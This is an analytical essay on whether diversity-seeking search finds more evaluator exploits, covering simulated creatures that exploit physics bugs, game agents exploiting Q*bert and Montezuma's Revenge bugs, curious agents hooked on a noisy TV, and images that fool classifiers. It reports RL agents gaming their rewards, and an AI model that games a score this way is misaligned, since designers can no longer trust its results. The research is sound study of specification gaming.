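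This protection can favor exploits somewhat, though, because a grid usually includes some combinations of features that no honest candidate can have, and MAP-Elites accepts any candidate that appears to have them. If honest designs can fill only 80 of 100 cells, a candidate that gets the evaluator to record the right numbers can take one of the other 20 without competing against any honest design. The cell for robots whose feet never touched the ground seemed impossible to fill honestly, although the designers accepted what filled it. The more such cells a grid has, the more likely protection is to raise the share of exploits.

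### One loophole in many niches

Goal switching lets an exploit spread after being discovered once. An offspring that inherits the exploit but behaves slightly differently can land in another cell and outscore its occupant.

The loophole can spread quickly. Suppose an archive has 100 occupied cells, and one elite uses a loophole that beats the honest solutions in every cell. Half its offspring inherit the loophole, and each offspring is equally likely to land in any cell. The first copy takes about 200 evaluations on average, because the algorithm picks that elite as a parent only 1 time in 100. After that, each copy is another possible parent. On average, the loophole occupies half the cells after about 1,030 evaluations and all of them after about 2,070. Real offspring tend to resemble their parents, so the loophole would spread more slowly, from cell to neighbouring cell.

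The archive ends with 100 exploits but still only one exploit type. Goal switching should therefore increase the number of niches per exploit and exploits' share of the results. The archive may lose types if copies of a strong exploit replace weaker exploits of other types.

Goal switching can also add types of exploit indirectly. A lineage might have to pass through several niches before it can produce a new loophole, and an archive may contain those intermediate steps. The proof by Qian and colleagues shows how useful a seemingly worthless step can be. In one of their two problems, each set has a weight, and the task is to choose the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that covers every element on a list. MAP-Elites keeps the lowest-weight collection found for each number of elements covered.

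In the proof, the search first finds the empty collection, which is useless as an answer but has zero cost, so it becomes the elite of its cell. The search then progresses through cells whose collections cover more and more elements, until it has a low-cost collection that covers all of them. A search that accepted only complete collections would discard the empty collection and lose this starting point.

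If a loophole lies at the end of such a route, an archive could find it when single-objective search would not. In experiments on images that fool a classifier, researchers have measured how often elites descend from other niches.

### Novelty without the skill

Selection for variety also adds a reward that the optimizer can earn in unintended ways. In ACES, false skill labels earned puzzles this reward because the descriptor misclassified them, but even a perfectly accurate descriptor can reward something useless.

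The clearest example is Lehman and Stanley's unenclosed maze, where novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. In the enclosed maze, a robot rewarded only for reaching a new end point still had to get around obstacles, because the easy end points soon ran out. In the unenclosed maze, it could drive into the empty area outside, where a slightly different heading led to another new end point. The descriptor recorded all these positions correctly, but they had nothing to do with getting through the maze.

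If the score is taken to be novelty, the wandering robots are exploits under the definition used here, because they score highly and a designer who wanted maze navigation would reject them. They count as one type of exploit, however many end points they reach. The experiment measured success at the maze, not the number of exploits. Selection by fitness didn't solve the problem either, since its 2 successes in 100 runs aren't significantly different from the 5 under selection for novelty.

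Another of Lehman and Stanley's experiments suggests that the size of the behaviour space alone was not the problem. They returned to the closed maze and recorded each robot's position up to 200 times during its run, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. Novelty search solved the maze about as efficiently as before. Lehman and Stanley think it helped that their networks started small and grew, so that simple behaviours came before chaotic ones.

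*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) is less optimistic about large spaces. It warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the space is vast or when some of its dimensions are unrelated to the task, so its own experiments add a fitness objective. The two views are compatible if what matters is how easily a candidate can look new. A 400-number descriptor in a closed maze still records where the robot drove. By contrast, Doncieux and colleagues imagine a descriptor that records only the direction the robot faces at the end, which a robot could exploit to produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot.

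A rule against repeating old solutions can have the same weakness. Agents have evaded such a rule by finding ways to count as different.

### Noise on a screen

The same problem appears in reinforcement learning. When rewards in the environment are rare, researchers often add a curiosity reward, which the agent (the learning program) gets for observations it can't predict. This assumes that unfamiliar things are hard to predict and become easier with experience.

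Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as a squared prediction error:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is what the agent observes, a is the action it takes and x′ is what it observes next. The function φ reduces an image to a short list of features, and f is a neural network trained to predict those features. As f improves, familiar places should yield less reward.

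Random noise stays unpredictable however much experience an agent has. If a television in the environment keeps switching to random pictures, an agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore keep earning reward by watching it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed using prediction error as a reward. An early remedy, also from 1991, was to reward a decrease in the error over time, which random noise does not produce.

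Burda and colleagues tested the effect of the television on an agent in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. With that reward alone, the agent never found the goal in any trial. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. When they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes still came to reach the goal consistently.

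Burda and colleagues saw no such effect in ordinary video games. Agents that learned from curiosity alone, with no access to the score, earned more points than a randomly acting agent in about three quarters of 48 Atari games. They suggest that game designers tend to put new things where they want players to go. In such games, playing properly may be the easiest way to find novelty.

Later methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. One gives the predictor only features that help identify the agent's actions, so that it ignores noise the agent can't affect. This fails if the agent can change the television picture with a remote control, because the agent's actions then cause the change. Another method, random network distillation, has the agent predict features of the current image instead of the next one. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), which classes television-watching as reward hacking,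 explains that this method works when a few pictures repeat, but that an endless supply of new ones could keep the agent watching forever.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested that case with white noise on a television that the agent carried through a maze and could watch at any time. Both random network distillation and an improved version of it gave their highest curiosity rewards for watching, but the improved version was less easily distracted and did far better at the task.

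Curious agents differ from the algorithms described so far because they compare an observation with a prediction rather than with an archive of past candidates. A store of past screens can have the same weakness, as it did when animated water held up the agent in *Pokémon Red*.

If every kind of exploit counts, adding a diversity reward should raise the number of exploit types found per budget and shorten the time to the first one, because the optimizer then has two rewards to exploit. Where each false behaviour fills a different niche, exploits' share of the archive and the number of niches per exploit should rise too. The number of *scoring* exploits could fall, however, because an agent that stays in front of a television for the novelty of its changing images isn't looking for faults in the rest of the environment.

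### Minimal criteria

One way to discourage worthless novelty is to set a minimal criterion, a test of basic competence that a candidate must pass before its novelty is rewarded. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) compares this to life on Earth, where an organism has to survive and physically copy itself but doesn't have to meet any further standard. In Chromaria, a simulated world from 2014, a creature can reproduce only if it plants itself somewhere with colours like its own.

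The minimal criterion entered evolutionary computation in 2010 as an extension of novelty search. In the unenclosed maze, the criterion could be that a robot must finish inside the maze's original outline. Robots that finished outside it would earn nothing, however unusual their positions, so the search would again have to make progress through the corridors. In the first tests, on two maze tasks, novelty search with a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or selection by fitness.

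A criterion excludes only the worthless behaviour that its designer anticipated. For example, a robot that slips through a wall because of a fault in the simulator still passes a rule that it must finish inside the maze. The criterion is also part of the evaluator and may have loopholes of its own. It can also be too strict. If robots had to reach the goal before their novelty counted, none of the early ones would qualify, and selection would have no basis for choosing among them.

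*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) uses no descriptor or novelty archive. Agents evolve to solve mazes while the mazes evolve and become more complex, and the only requirement is a minimal criterion. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and of successful routes through them. Because the method has no measure of difference to game, any exploits would have to come from the criterion or the simulator.

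A person can also steer the search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and combines it with human choices about which candidates to develop. A person watching the search can reject useless variations without having written a rule against them.

### A budget spread thin

Everything so far depends on the search having time to develop the exploits it comes across. Suppose a search is limited to 10,000 evaluations and divides them evenly among 100 niches. Each elite then gets only about 100 offspring, so an exploit that needs 2,000 successive refinements may never appear.

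MAP-Elites picks the right elite only 1 time in 100, so it would need about 200,000 evaluations to complete the sequence even if every offspring of that elite were an improvement. Single-objective search could finish in 2,000 if each refinement raised the score and selection stayed with the same lineage.

This calculation treats the niches as separate. Goal switching reduces the disadvantage, because an exploit that has spread to half the archive can receive half the evaluations. The disadvantage is greatest at the beginning, when the exploit occupies only one niche and receives few evaluations.

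Bossek and Sudholt derive the extra search time for a very easy problem called OneMax, in which a string's score is its number of ones. For strings of length n, a search with a single cell, which is a simple evolutionary algorithm, finds the best string in expected time of order n log n. With a cell for each number of ones, filling all n + 1 cells takes order n² log n, which is longer by a factor of about n, or roughly the number of cells. As the cells fill, the algorithm spends more of its evaluations on parents far from the edge of the explored region, but only parents near the edge are likely to produce a string that fills a new cell. The longer search does return a string for every cell.

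Using fewer, wider cells can make this problem worse. Suppose one cell holds strings with 0 to 4 ones and the next holds strings with 5 to 9. On OneMax, the elite of the second cell soon has 9 ones, the highest score possible there. Its offspring can then enter the first cell only by losing at least five ones in a single mutation. Strings with 5 ones were much closer, but the search has already replaced them. Bossek and Sudholt show that the time to fill the grid grows exponentially with cell width, as long as there is more than one cell. With a coarse grid, the search can therefore discard the stepping stones to a loophole while the loophole's own cell is still empty.

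Whether variety helps an optimizer find an exploit therefore depends on how the score changes between the starting point and the exploit. If the score rises all the way, dividing the budget among niches only delays the discovery, by a factor that grows with the number of niches. If the route first passes through low scores, single-objective search may take exponentially longer or never find the exploit, and the delay from using an archive is small by comparison.

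Search on a limited budget should find fewer of the exploit types that need long refinement, and take longer to find the first one. The limit should have much less effect on loopholes that a few mutations can reach. An archive should therefore contain a wider range of crude exploits and fewer polished ones than single-objective search would find on the same budget.

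## Exploits in evolved creatures, robots and game agents

Many of the best-known exploits come from simulated creatures and video games, and most of these were found by searches that selected for a high score. Experiments that rewarded variety in similar simulators and games have reported only a few exploits. The only substantial count they reported is of a single bug that turned up in run after run.

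### Exploits from searches for a high score

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network that drove its joints and evolved together with its body. Creatures on land were scored on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but Lehman and colleagues report that the first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some added a somersault to keep moving. If a stiff pole 20 metres tall toppled, its middle would move about 10 metres sideways, for an average speed of about 1 metre per second. Sims removed this advantage by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

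The water simulator had a different fault. It first used Euler's method, which advances a simulation in small time steps and treats each speed as constant until the next step. This works well for slow movements but can add energy to fast ones. The simplest case is a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, whose energy should stay constant. Under Euler's method, each step changes it to

new energy = old energy × (1 + ω²Δt²)

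where Δt is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains about 10% in energy over 1,000 steps. If it oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows about 21,000-fold. Sims's swimmers profited from this kind of error by rapidly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Peter Krcah later built a modern version of Sims's system and evolved creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some creatures now did nearly ten times better. They were long poles with a few large blocks on top, and they kicked their foot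 off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Nick Cheney's team evolved soft robots made of small cubes, some of which swelled and shrank like muscles. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cubes. Some robots evolved to have only a few cubes. The longer steps let their lowest cubes sink further into the floor before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them back out. These repeated pushes gave the robots extra energy, so they vibrated and drifted quickly along the ground. To prevent this, the team increased the damping at the floor, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

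The largest jump in score came from the Atari game *Q\*bert*. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained game-playing neural networks with a simple evolution strategy, which makes many random changes to a network and combines those that score best. One agent finished the first level in a particular sequence, and the game failed to move on to the second. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points until the time limit, finishing with nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. Lehman and colleagues add that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games with different starting conditions, so a single test would probably have missed the exploit.

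The agents also learned to jump off the platform when an enemy was beside them, because the enemy followed and died. *Back to Basics* explains that the agent lost a life but earned enough points to replace it. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write instead that the game never counted the lost life.

None of these searches rewarded unusual behaviour, although Lehman and Stanley note that Krcah's system protected variety among genomes. Some searches found another exploit after the researchers had removed the first. For example, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got one with every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, and the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law. Repeated searches for a high score can therefore also find several types of exploit if researchers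 fix each one before searching again. The total from several rounds of repair isn't comparable with the number collected in an archive during one run.

### Thirty-two stories from 90 submissions

All these examples appear in the 2018 collection of anecdotes. Its organisers asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection doesn't include the number of runs that produced no exploits.

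The stories appear under 27 headings, a few of which cover several experiments. The table groups the headings by type of search. Its last column counts the headings in two of the collection's categories, misspecified scores and unintended debugging, which contain most of the exploits.

| Kind of search | Headings | In the two categories |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by an explicit score | 17 | 9 |
| Artificial-life models for studying evolution | 6 | 1 |
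| Search for the best candidate in many niches | 2 | 0 |
| One experiment with niches and one with a score | 1 | 1 |
| Selection by a person | 1 | 0 |

The only three headings that involve searches with many niches cover the elbow-walking robot, the forced gripper, and a program that evolved pictures good enough for an art exhibition. Some systems in the first row also protected genetic variety, so the row isn't purely single-objective search.

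The table is good evidence that exploits don't require diversity pressure. It can't show which kind of search finds them more often, because that depends on how many runs of each kind researchers did. If they had done 90,000 runs with a score and 1,000 with niches, nine stories from the first group and one from the second would mean that a run with niches was ten times as likely to yield a story. If the numbers of runs were equal, it would be one-ninth as likely.

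The selection of stories probably also affected the proportions. The organisers wanted surprises, and a robot that walks on its elbows makes a better story than a routine programming error. Two of the three lead organisers, Lehman and Clune, had helped invent novelty search and MAP-Elites, so they may have been more likely to hear stories about those methods.

Published experiments can leave out exploits that the search found. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the bug, repeat the experiment and describe the final version as if it were the only one. The absence of exploits from a paper is therefore only weak evidence that the search found none. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often surprises occur.

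### Creatures with many kinds of body

Sims's varied creatures came from many independent simulations, according to his web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. Single runs of such systems usually converged on one type of body. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley adapted Krcah's software to produce a variety of good bodies in a single run. Their experiment is therefore the closest counterpart to the tipping poles.

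The experiment compared four methods, which selected for distance travelled, for novelty of body, for both, or for novelty and local competition. Each method had 15 runs of 500 generations with 1,000 creatures, or about 30 million creatures across the four methods. Every method also rewarded variety among genomes, so even the one that selected only for distance favoured some diversity.

Lehman and Stanley measured how well the final populations covered the possible bodies by laying a grid over height, mass and number of moving joints, then adding up the distances from each grid point to the nearest creature. Selection for novelty alone and for novelty with local competition covered the space best, and selection for distance travelled covered it worst. Local competition typically kept worm-like crawlers, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers in the same population. However, creatures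 travelled farthest when selection rewarded novelty and all of them competed with one another on distance travelled.

Another of their measures, "niche exploitation", compares the best traveller in each niche with the best that any run found there, on a logarithmic scale. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with loopholes. Local competition scored highest, which means that it produced good travellers of many builds.

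Lehman and Stanley report no physics exploits, which is a little surprising because they also scored distance travelled, and that could reward a creature for falling over. Heights in their experiment ranged up to 1.5 metres, so a fall would have moved a creature's middle by less than a metre. That wouldn't beat a good runner, but it might have won a niche for very tall, light bodies, where they say effective movement is difficult. They show only four creatures from a typical run, so they could have overlooked some that fell.

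Lehman later helped lead the collection of anecdotes, which includes stories from Krcah's software but none from this experiment. Lehman would have had good reason to include obvious exploits if the populations had been full of them, so their absence makes it less likely that exploits were common. It doesn't rule out a few in obscure niches.

### Soft robots

Mouret and Clune found something odd when they applied MAP-Elites to soft robots in the simulator Cheney's team had used. A robot could occupy any part of a 10 × 10 × 10 block of cubes and use four materials: two kinds of muscle that contracted in turn, soft tissue, and a stiff material like bone. The score was the distance travelled in ten seconds. The descriptors were the percentage of the block that the robot filled and the percentage of cubes made of bone. Each was divided into 128 intervals, which gave a grid of 16,384 cells.

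A narrow column of the grid, at about 7% full, contained unusually fast robots. They were upright sheets one cube thick, and Mouret and Clune attribute their advantage over thicker robots to "some quirk of the simulator". The sheets ranged from all muscle to mostly bone, so the same quirk helped robots win many cells.

The descriptor limits how far these robots could spread. A sheet one cube thick fills at most 10 × 10 = 100 of the block's 1,000 cubes, or 10%, so it can't enter a niche for bulkier robots, however fast it is. But it can win niches with different amounts of bone. A full column would contain 128 elites, less than 1% of the grid, but they would all depend on one loophole.

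The sheets are less clearly exploits. Mouret and Clune present them as an interesting discovery and don't say they would reject them. Anyone who wanted to build the robots would probably reject them, since a real sheet wouldn't benefit from a fault in the simulator.

Mouret and Clune guess that ordinary optimisation might need hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal this part of the grid, but they don't report whether their comparison runs ever produced a sheet. Their preliminary results cover 8 runs of MAP-Elites, 7 of selection for distance alone and 5 of selection for both distance and diversity. MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid, but its best distances didn't differ significantly from those of the other methods.

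The MAP-Elites paper doesn't mention tiny vibrating robots, perhaps because Cheney's team had already patched the simulator. Selection for a score found one fault and MAP-Elites apparently found another, but if the simulator changed in between, this doesn't show that either method was better at finding faults.

*Improving Evolvability of Morphologies and Controllers of Developmental Soft-Bodied Robots* (2015) makes a more direct comparison. Researchers at Nagoya University evolved flat, soft robots that grew from a single cell into bodies of up to about 250 cells. They tested swimming and walking, each with two types of muscle control. Novelty search used the robot's final position as its descriptor, while the other method, NEAT, selected for distance. Each method had 20 runs per combination of task and muscle control, for a total of 80.

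The researchers had anticipated that a newly grown robot could gain distance just by settling when gravity came on. To prevent this exploit, they waited until its body had stopped moving before they activated its muscles and began measuring distance.

In 158 of the 160 runs, the best robot moved with a repeating gait. The two exceptions were a tall robot that expanded a muscle on its side and fell over, and a swimmer that contracted once and coasted. The researchers treat them as local optima, but the falling robot is much like those that Sims rejected. Both exceptions came from the half of the runs that selected for distance, but two cases are too few to show a difference between the methods, since both would land in that half by chance about one time in four.

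The comparison also covers only the best robot from each run. Novelty search rewards a robot for stopping anywhere new, even if it got there by falling or by contracting only once. In the walking experiments, the archives gradually filled with robots that stopped at almost every point between the best ones going left and right. The researchers didn't count how many had only fallen or coasted. Novelty search also tended to find good gaits sooner, so it may have discovered just as many of these tricks without the best robot at the end of a run using one.

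### An archive of game states

The clearest count comes from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A player must make precise sequences of hundreds of moves between rewards, so an agent that learns only from the score has little to guide it. The algorithm in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) builds an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 × 8 pixels with a few levels of brightness, and treats screens that then look identical as the same place, called a cell.

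The algorithm picks a cell from the archive, favouring those that seem likely to lead somewhere new, and restores the saved game from that point. It then makes random moves briefly and saves every new cell it reaches. If it reaches an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, it replaces the stored route. The archive works much like the one in MAP-Elites, except that each elite is a route through the game.

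Go-Explore completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a bug known as the "treasure room curse". The treasure room comes at the end of the level, and the game normally moves the player on after a while, but a certain sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before using the results to train the final agents.

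The bug was little known but not new, and the 51 runs count as repeated discoveries of one exploit type. The figure doesn't show how many cells of each archive contained routes that used the bug. The runs show how reliably a search can find the same exploit, but they aren't evidence of many different exploits spread across niches.

There was no equivalent search without an archive. Earlier agents trained only on the score had reached at most 2,500 points and never completed the first level, so they could not exploit a bug at the end of it. The archive presumably helped Go-Explore reach the end of the level. From there, exploiting the bug earned the most points, and a preference for higher scores was enough to retain the exploit.

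Restoring saved games may also have made a large difference. Suppose a random attempt triggers the bug 1 time in 500. An algorithm that returned to the treasure room 1,500 times would have about a 95% chance of finding the bug, compared with about 4% for an agent that got there only 20 times. A score-only search that could restore saved games in the treasure room would have the same advantage, so the 51 runs don't measure the effect of diversity pressure alone.

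*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a version of Go-Explore that uses a trained agent to return to promising places. Because dying carried no penalty, the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. The *Q\*bert* agent had found a similar trick without diversity pressure. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, sacrificing lives often left the agent on its last life, when a bug in the emulator stopped it from reaching the next level. The researchers prevented this by ending each game at the first death.

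They also found that the emulator recorded a score above 1 million as a loss of 1 million points. No earlier agent had scored nearly enough to reveal this error. Both bugs hindered the agent, so they aren't exploits, but they show that an effective search can uncover faults without benefiting from them.

In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) found a new exploit in the same game with another search method, which runs many copies of the game at once. When the player in one copy dies, that copy restarts from the surviving copy with the most points. If several are tied, it uses the one with the least familiar screen, as measured by random network distillation. Points are rare, so ties are common and unfamiliarity often decides where the search goes next. Unlike Go-Explore, the method doesn't keep an archive of cells.

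The search found a previously undocumented bug that gave endless reward in one room. Mhammedi and Cohan blocked it with a rule that treated the exploit as a death. They don't report how many runs had found it. In a separate test, they removed the preference for unfamiliar screens and exploration failed, which suggests that score alone might not have led the search to the bug. But once a search has found such a bug, selection for score will keep it, so it needs no protection from competition.

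## Images that fool a classifier in every category

The searches for variety in robots and games turned up only a few known exploits, but one archive of evolved pictures had probable exploits in most of its niches. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran MAP-Elites with an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture a confidence for every category on a fixed list. They hoped for recognisable pictures of starfish, baseballs and hundreds of other things, but mostly got static and abstract patterns that a person wouldn't have recognised. The classifier placed many of them in a category with more than 99% confidence.

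### One niche for each category

The experiments used two early classifiers. LeNet learned to recognize handwritten digits from the 60,000 training images in the MNIST collection, and it misclassified about 1% of new digits. AlexNet learned from 1.3 million images in the ImageNet collection to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs.

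Each category was a niche, and the classifier's confidence in that category was the score. Each new image competed in every category and could win several at once, whereas a robot in a grid of heights and weights belongs to only one cell.

An archive of this kind can therefore be full before it contains anything good. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation*, built a similar archive for half-second sounds, using the 521 categories of a sound classifier, and the first random sound filled every category. When they let each sound compete only in the category where the classifier gave it the highest confidence, the archive ended up 57.4% full on average. Confidence therefore matters much more here than the number of occupied niches.

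A classifier of this type computes a raw score for each category and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%:

confidence in category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

where zᵢ is the raw score for category i and n is the number of categories. If the raw score for starfish is 12 and the other 999 are all 0, the confidence in starfish is about 99.4%. It is also 99.4% if the scores are 7 and −5, because only the differences count. A picture can therefore get a very high confidence without scoring well in absolute terms, as long as every other category scores much worse. AlexNet's list had no entry for "none of these".

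Because the confidences add up to 100%, an image can exceed 50% in only one category. An archive with high confidence in every category must therefore contain a different image for each, whereas a single exploit could score highly in every niche when the niches were paint colours. The images might still all rely on the same loophole.

An image's score and niche also come from the same network. An image that fools the network gets both a false label and a high score for that label, and no other part of the search can detect the error.

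### Static and patterns

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of storing an image as a genome. The direct encoding stores each pixel separately. A 28 × 28 greyscale digit needs one number per pixel, or 784 in total, and a 256 × 256 ImageNet picture needs three per pixel for colour, or 196,608. The search starts from random noise and changes each number independently, so the results look like television static.

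The indirect encoding uses a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and outputs its colour. The network combines simple functions that produce regular patterns. For example, a bell curve applied to x makes the left half of the picture mirror the right, and a sine wave applied to y repeats a pattern from top to bottom. One mutation can change the whole picture in a coordinated way.

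There was good reason to expect CPPNs to produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred some with them by repeatedly selecting the images they liked, and AlexNet's top label for these pictures often matched the names people had given them.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 10 digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
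| LeNet, 10 digits | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 categories | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, 1,000 categories | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

With the pixel encoding, every run produced an image for each digit that the classifier labeled with at least 99.99% confidence, in fewer than 50 generations. None of these images looked like handwriting. The CPPN images classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

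On ImageNet, AlexNet classified the CPPN images about as confidently as real photographs. Its median confidence was 86.7% for the test photographs it labelled correctly and 60.3% for all test photographs. The pixel-encoded images scored much lower, although they still exceeded 99% confidence in 45 categories.

The gap between the two ImageNet experiments comes from the encoding and how the researchers tuned it, since both experiments used the same algorithm and the same niches, and therefore the same pressure for variety. In the pixel encoding, each number started with a 10% chance of mutating, and that chance halved every 1,000 generations. After generation 15,000, offspring differed from their parents in fewer than one of their 196,608 numbers on average, so the last quarter of the run could have added very little.

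Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that classifiers like these learn only to tell categories apart. A network can do this by dividing up the space of all possible images, most of which look nothing like a photograph. Each category's region may then be far larger than the part that contains real examples, and the network assigns high confidence to any image deep inside the region, however strange. A model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur could assign lower confidence to the strange ones, but in 2014 such models didn't work well on a collection as large and varied as ImageNet.

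To fool the classifier, evolution had to produce only the features that set a category apart. The starfish picture had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the baseball had red stitching on white, and the remote control had a grid of buttons. Many images also repeated one element over and over, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often dropped a little.

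The exploits are hard to count. The researchers themselves judged the images unrecognisable, and they add that some do resemble their category once the viewer knows what it is. The 88.11% figure is a median confidence, not the share of the archive that consisted of exploits.

### What the archive contributed

Nguyen and colleagues write that their results were "unaffected" by using MAP-Elites instead of evolving images for one category at a time. They chose MAP-Elites because it needed less computing. The classifier returns all 1,000 confidences for each image, and a search for one category uses only one of them.

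The paper doesn't show the data for that comparison, but it does show fooling images from another single-objective search, gradient ascent. This method uses the network's internal calculations to work out how to change each pixel to raise confidence in a chosen category. It reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images in the 20 categories shown. Those images looked different from both kinds of evolved image, so changing the search method produced another variety of exploit without any reward for diversity.

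The archive therefore wasn't necessary for producing fooling images, though it made them easier to collect. Demanding variety may still have affected the number found, because running a separate search for each of 1,000 categories is also a way of demanding variety. A search for the highest confidence in *any* category could stop at a single fooling image.

Within a run, related categories often had similar champions. One type of image got high confidence for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to common ancestry. A separate run produced different images for the same lizards and dogs, so there was more than one way to fool the network in each of these categories. An archive that keeps one image per category can't show this, because it discards the second-best image even if that image fools the network in a completely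 different way. Repeating the whole search may therefore find more types of exploit than adding categories close to existing ones.

Dogs and cats were also the hardest categories to fake. One possible reason is that AlexNet's categories include many breeds, and an image that scores equally well for two of them gets at most 50% for either. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned dogs and cats better because it had seen so many photographs of them.

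Some of the images fooled networks they hadn't evolved against. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label for about 64% of the images, though both were at least 99% confident for only about 6%. Agreement was lower between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design. The two networks agreed on the label for 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Random agreement among 1,000 categories would be about 0.1%, so the networks shared some weaknesses but not many others.

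The researchers then made the evaluator stricter by averaging the confidences of three networks, so an image could reach 90% only if each network gave it at least 70%. After 4,000 generations, evolution had still reached 90% in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

### Retraining on the fooling images

An obvious fix is to train the classifier on the images that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 images that had fooled LeNet into an eleventh category, for fooling images, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved images to fool that network, added 1,000 of them to the eleventh category and trained another network. They repeated this until they had tested 15 networks.

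The retrained networks learned to reject the old images, but evolution kept finding new ones. Median confidence fell to 72.5% against the fourth network and 76.1% against the seventh. It stayed above 97% against the other 13, even at the end, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. Each round used a newly trained network, which may have had faults the earlier ones lacked, so the later images aren't necessarily exploits that the first search missed.

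On ImageNet, by contrast, the researchers retrained the network with an added category of 9,000 CPPN images, about seven times as many as a normal category had, and the median confidence that evolved images reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network was no worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Retraining with a smaller share of fooling images had not prevented fooling.

To find out what the new network had learned, they tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the new category, so it had learned to spot the style that CPPNs produce. That style is easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which may be why the repair worked on only one of the collections. The defence also rejected many pictures that people could recognise. They didn't test the defence against pixel static or gradient ascent, which don't produce that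 style.

For ImageNet, the images seem closer to one exploit type in hundreds of niches than to hundreds of exploit types. The archive contained hundreds of high-confidence images, each with features suited to its own category, but the repair defeated most of them together by adding one category. We would expect this if they all depended on a single fault, that the network had never had to deal with pictures of this kind.

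### Innovation Engines

The same researchers also used this method to make art. They called the combination of a diversity-seeking algorithm and a classifier an Innovation Engine. The niches were again the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the genomes were CPPNs and the score was the classifier's confidence. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune describes the resulting images as high-quality and recognisable.

Nguyen and colleagues report that a selection of their fooling images won an award at a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of submissions and gave awards to 21.3%. *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, counts an award at a university art show as a success of the Innovation Engine. A picture can fail as a likeness, because nobody would name the object without help, and still succeed as an artistic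 depiction of it. Whether the picture is an exploit depends on whether the designer wanted a likeness or an artistic depiction.

Lehman, Risi and Clune extended the method to 3D objects and asked people what they saw. Their program multiplied the classifier's confidences from six views of each object, so one bad view could ruin the score. In the better of their long runs, after 2.5 million evaluations, the average confidence over the six views passed 85% in 18.2% of the niches.

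Twenty-three volunteers then answered 20 questions. Each question named a category and showed three evolved objects to rank by how closely they resembled it. The classifier's confidence in the category was above 95% for one object and about 20% for another, while the third object had evolved for an unrelated category. The volunteers generally agreed with the classifier's order, and they did not collectively prefer the unrelated object in any question.

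This is reasonable evidence that high confidence went with some real likeness, but the test was easy. The volunteers knew the category and only had to compare three objects, so someone could pick the most banana-like shape without being willing to call it a banana. The questions also came only from niches where the search had done well.

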